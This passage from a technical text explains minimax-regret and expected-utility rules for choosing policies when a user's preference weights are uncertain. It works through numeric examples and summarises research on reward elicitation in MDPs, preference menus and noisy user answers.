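As on the smooth front discussed earlier, the average losses from the two errors add up (0.04 and 0.07 separately, 0.11 together), but the worst losses don't. The worst losses are 0.5 and 0.7 separately and 1.4 together, which is more than their sum. Reporting only averages would therefore miss the users for whom the two errors amplify each other.

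## Selection rules that limit the loss

A user's answers rarely fix the weights exactly. Suppose they only narrow w, the weight on the first objective, to between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer who assumes w = 0.6 selects B = (9, 2) over A = (6, 6). If the true weight is 0.5, the user loses 0.5 in utility. The developer can instead keep every utility function that fits the answers, called the plausible set, and choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them.

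### Minimax regret

The pairwise regret of s against s′ is the most a user could lose by getting s instead of s′:

max over plausible u of [u(s′) − u(s)].

The maximum regret of s is its largest pairwise regret against any member of S. The minimax-regret choice is the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The values for w between 0.5 and 0.6 are as follows.

| Chosen policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
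|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 6) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| B = (9, 2) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C = (2, 9) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The rule selects A, and the user loses at most 0.2 relative to any other policy in S. The earlier bound for weight errors is much weaker here. A point estimate of 0.55 also selects A, but with a weight error of up to 0.05 that bound is 0.7, because it includes the loss from confusing B with C, which can't happen in this range.

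For linear utilities, the pairwise regrets can be found by solving the linear program described earlier once for each policy against each rival, which takes 600 programs for the 25 policies of the Los Angeles housing study. Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* describes a shortcut. Each answer cuts the possible weights with a flat boundary, and a linear function over the remaining region is largest at a corner, so each policy only needs to be compared with the best member of S at every corner. This works well with few objectives or few answers, since otherwise the number of corners grows quickly. The example has only two corners, 0.5 and 0.6.

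Wilson's main concern is that the result depends on units. In his example, a company chooses between two versions of a product, worth (20, 2) and (44, 1), where the first number measures reputation and the second is profit in euros. The company says it likes (20, 2) at least as much as (24, 1). With weights that sum to 1, the maximum regrets are 4 for the first version and 1 for the second, so the second looks better. Counting profit in cents changes the regrets to about 19 and 100, so the first looks better. The products and the company's preferences are the same in both cases, but making the weights sum to 1 changes the relative sizes of the plausible utilities when the unit changes.

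Regret compares losses under different utility functions, so those functions need a common scale. Here, fixing the value of one euro at 1 sets that scale. The regrets are then 5 euros and 1 euro, whichever unit the records use. This works only if the answers guarantee that money matters to the user. Otherwise, the regret in euros could be unlimited.

### The two-term certificate

Maximum regret within S says nothing about policies that S lacks. To cover those as well, take any plausible u and split the total loss of the chosen policy ŝ as before:

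u(best achievable) − u(ŝ)
= [u(best achievable) − u(best in S)] + [u(best in S) − u(ŝ)]
≤ worst coverage loss over the plausible set + maximum regret of ŝ.

If the true utility is in the plausible set, the total loss is at most this sum. Unlike the joint bound, this one requires no Lipschitz constant or estimate of δ.

The bound is invalid without both terms. If A is removed from S and the range of weights stays at 0.5 to 0.6, B is at least as good as C throughout, so B's maximum regret within S is zero. But a user with a weight of 0.5 still loses 0.5 because A is missing. If A is in S, the coverage term is zero, but a user with a weight of 0.6 who gets A still loses 0.2.

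A developer doesn't know the true coverage loss but can use a certified bound on it, such as the one from optimistic linear support, restricted to the plausible weights. The developer can then choose the next step based on which term is larger. The table applies this rule, starting when the planner has found only B and C.

| Policies found | Plausible weights | Choice and its maximum regret | Bound on coverage loss | Next step |
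|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.5 to 0.6 | B, 0 | 3.5 | Solve at 0.5, which finds A |
| A, B, C | 0.5 to 0.6 | A, 0.2 | 0.43 | Solve at 4/7, which finds nothing better |
| A, B, C | 0.5 to 0.6 | A, 0.2 | 0 | Ask the user to compare A with B |
| A, B, C | One side of 4/7 | A or B, 0 | 0 | Stop |

Asking questions at the start would have been useless, because the regret was already zero and nearly all the uncertainty was about missing policies. Finding A then raised the regret from 0 to 0.2, so a rising regret term can be a sign of progress.

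The rule is only a guide. Answering a question may be a greater burden on a busy expert than an hour of computing is on the developer, and an answer can shrink both terms because it also rules out weights at which S might be poor. If the recorded values are inexact, a linear user's certificate must increase by 2η, the same amount as a coverage bound alone. Adding 2η to each term separately would be more than necessary, because errors in the value of the best policy in S cancel when the terms are summed.

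### Regan and Boutilier's work on uncertain rewards

Savage described minimax regret in 1954, long before it was used to select policies, but did not endorse it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) applied it to decision problems in which the user has revealed only upper and lower bounds on each reward.

Most earlier work on such problems used maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier object that this is too conservative, as the running example shows when the weights range from 0.5 to 0.9. Maximin picks A, whose utility is always 6, over B, whose utility could be as low as 5.5. But choosing A could lose the user 2.3 in utility relative to B, while choosing B could lose at most 0.5 relative to A, so minimax regret picks B.

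The method asks yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least some amount. It picks a reward that is still uncertain and often matters to either the current policy or the rival policy that causes its maximum regret. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the intervals around the rewards still had 68% of their original total width. Finding a good policy can therefore take far fewer questions than learning the user's utility accurately. Always asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

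Computing the regret was slow, however, because any policy could be the rival. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), the same researchers used the fact that the worst rival is always optimal for some plausible reward. They call such policies nondominated, a narrower use of the term than in Pareto dominance. Once these policies are known, solving one small linear program for each is enough to find a candidate's maximum regret.

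The number of nondominated policies grows from about 10 on average with four reward parameters to about 6,100 with eight, but a partial set is often good enough. On problems with 256 states, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. The paper also proves that if a partial set has a coverage loss of at most ε for every plausible reward, the resulting policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the lowest possible.

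Here the chosen policy needn't belong to the partial set, and it may randomise. Randomising can reduce the maximum regret. For example, running A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7 has a maximum regret of 0.14 over the range 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 for A alone. But the user may not accept a lottery, as with the medicines and dams at the start.

Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* also uses the two-term certificate, as a stopping rule. Questioning ends once the minimax regret computed from a partial set, plus that set's largest coverage loss, falls below a tolerance. They tested the rule on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, where a caregiver answers questions about how to weigh progress, delay and intrusive prompts.

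One version kept a fixed set with less than 5% of the nondominated policies. The other dropped policies that the answers had ruled out and computed new ones during the ten seconds or so that the caregiver spent considering each question.

| | Fixed set | Updated set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to cut the bound to 20% of its initial value | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Eventual result | Stalls at about 18% after 40 questions | Optimal policy after about 60 questions |

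The fixed set stalled, like the uniform plans of Botros and colleagues, because it lacked some policies. Updating the set required no extra time from the caregiver, and because the range of plausible rewards was shrinking, adding new policies did not slow the computation.

### Expected utility under a posterior

Minimax regret treats a barely plausible weight the same as a very likely one. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) compares minimax regret with the Bayesian alternative, in which the developer starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, updates it after each answer, and recommends the policy with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

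For linear utilities, a policy's expected utility is its utility at the average weights. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.55 and the rule selects A, as minimax regret does. The average loss is 0.03 with A and 0.18 with B.

Now suppose w is 0.6 with probability 90% and 0.5 with probability 10%. The average weight is 0.59, and B has the higher expected utility, 6.13 against 6. Minimax regret still selects A, because the loss is at most 0.2 with A but reaches 0.5 with B for one user in ten. The average loss over many such users is 0.18 with A and only 0.05 with B.

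A developer who serves many users and trusts the probabilities has good reason to prefer the expected-utility rule. For a single high-stakes decision, or when the probabilities are little more than guesses, a guaranteed limit on the loss may be worth a higher average loss. The developer can also combine the rules by selecting a policy by expected utility and reporting its maximum regret, since the certificate holds for any member of S.

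### Short menus

A developer can also offer the user a menu of a few policies and let them choose. The menu's regret is the most the user could lose by taking the best policy on it instead of the best policy in S. This is the menu's coverage loss relative to S, with the user's own judgement in place of û.

When w could be anything from 0 to 1, the best one-item menu, {A}, had a largest loss of 3, and the best two-item menu, {B, C}, had a largest loss of 0.5, as calculated earlier. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding the second item. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a related problem, where a few policies must be prepared before the environment is known. For example, a rescue team may have time to rehearse only a few plans before it learns which routes a disaster has blocked. Across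 all the paper's test problems, going from one prepared policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. The uncertainty there is mainly about the environment, although the possible environments may also differ in their rewards. Optimising even a single policy to minimise its largest regret is NP-hard in that setting, but choosing one from a finished set is not.

The best pair in the example, B and C, leaves out A, the best single policy. A developer who builds the menu one item at a time would start with A, and adding either B or C would leave the maximum regret at 3. This shortcut does less harm when the goal is expected utility. With evenly spread weights, the pair it produces has an expected utility of 6.64, compared with 7.25 for B and C.

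A user's pick from a menu also gives information about their utility. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best menu of a given size is also the best question of that size to ask next, under both minimax regret and expected utility. The developer can therefore use the same menu to help the user choose and to learn their preferences. In the range 0.5 to 0.6, the menu of A and B has zero regret, and the user's pick settles the choice. The theorem covers only the next question, so choosing the best question at each step may not produce the best series.

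*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) tested the Bayesian version. It models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't assume a particular formula, and allows for wrong answers. Each question compares the two solutions that would make the best two-item menu at that point. At the end, the method offers the menu whose best item has the highest expected utility.

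The method can search all possible solutions while it asks questions, or it can select a posteriori from a precomputed front. The researchers tested both options on four optimisation problems with simulated users. Each user answered 12 to 30 initial comparisons of random solutions, depending on the problem, and then 50 chosen by the method.

| Problem | Objectives | Form of the user's utility |
|---|---|---|
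| DTLZ7 | 3 | Linear |
| DTLZ2 | 6 | Distance from an ideal point |
| WFG3 | 9 | Exponential |
| Car cab design | 9 | Sum of piecewise linear functions |

They measured the total loss. With three objectives, the precomputed front was accurate and a-posteriori selection did better. With six objectives, and in the car problem, a-posteriori selection improved quickly at first and then levelled off, because the front was too coarse to contain a solution close to the user's favourite. The version that kept searching continued to improve. Regan and Boutilier saw the same levelling off with a fixed set of policies, although the utilities here were mostly non-linear.

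In separate tests on three of the problems, Huber and colleagues compared menus of 1, 4 and 16 solutions. Larger menus generally reduced the loss, especially after few questions or when the answers were noisy, but each extra item helped less. The noisy users chose wrongly in about 15% of comparisons between top solutions, but the loss calculation assumes that they always pick the best item from the final menu. A real person who confuses two good options would probably also make mistakes when choosing among 16, so these results overstate the benefit of long menus.

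### When the plausible set is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the plausible set containing the true utility. Suppose a user's true weight is 0.3, so C is the best policy, with a utility of 6.9. When comparing B with C, the user clicks on B by mistake, which rules out every weight below 0.5. The user then correctly prefers A to B, which leaves weights from 0.5 to 4/7. A now has zero maximum regret over the remaining weights, and the certificate is zero if S is complete, but selecting A loses the user 0.9 in utility.

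The two answers don't reveal the mistake, and a method that stops at zero regret would stop before a third comparison. A seemingly redundant comparison of A with C would reveal it, because the user would choose C and no weight fits all three answers.

Different kinds of error need different safeguards. For near-ties, Zilberstein and colleagues allow a margin, so a preference for x over y shows only that y is not better by more than that margin. Suppose a user with a true weight of 0.55 wrongly prefers B to A. Without a margin, this answer limits the weight to between 4/7 (about 0.571) and 0.6, and the calculated maximum regret of B is zero. A margin of 0.2 extends the range down to 0.543, which includes the true weight. The maximum regret of B is then 0.2, which covers the actual loss of 0.15.

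A margin that small doesn't help with an outright mistake like the click on B. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) count how many of the user's answers each weight vector contradicts. They keep every vector with at most k more contradictions than the best-fitting one, and stop asking questions when a single option is best for all the remaining vectors. With k = 1, all weights from 0 to 1 remain after two answers from the user who clicked on B by mistake, so the questions continue.

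The method discards wrong weight vectors as the user answers more questions. Suppose the user errs independently on 10% of questions, and a wrong vector disagrees with the true one on ten of them. On average, the wrong vector will contradict nine of those ten answers and the true vector will contradict one. The method needs no prior distribution, and Escamocher and colleagues designed it to avoid the heavy computation that makes Bayesian methods slow in live use. But if a user consistently misreads one objective, the errors aren't independent, and more questions of the same kind won't correct them.

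Margins and allowances for slips don't help if every function in the plausible set has the wrong form. In the earlier example where the user's true utility is the minimum of the two objectives, narrowing a linear weight to between 0.58 and 0.6 gives B a maximum regret of zero, although the user's true loss from B is 4. Adding the minimum to the plausible set raises B's maximum regret to 4, while A's is 0.2. If the developer can say only that the true utility is within δ of some plausible one, both on S and at the best achievable policy, the certificate must grow by 2δ.

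### The cost of caution

A wider plausible set is safer but can lead to a worse choice. If w lies between 0.5 and 0.65, the maximum regret is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so the rule selects B. Extending the range down to 0.45 raises B's maximum regret to 0.85, so the rule selects A instead. If the true weight is 0.65, the user loses 0.55 in utility because of the wider range.

Under minimax regret, adding a policy to S can also change the selection when the new policy isn't selected. Suppose the weight range stays at 0.5 to 0.65 and the planner adds a policy worth (5, 7.4). The new policy beats B by 0.7 at a weight of 0.5, so B's maximum regret rises to 0.7. A's stays at 0.55, and the new policy's is 0.71. The selection moves from B to A, although neither policy has changed and the user has answered no further questions. Under the expected-utility rule, an added policy can change the selection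 only by being selected itself. A developer using minimax regret should therefore recompute the choice whenever the planner adds to S.

Caution also takes more of the user's time. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest only to prove that the policy was good. Whether that proof is worth the effort depends on the stakes. It may well be for a heart allocation policy, but someone choosing how a robot should vacuum the floor would probably rather stop early.
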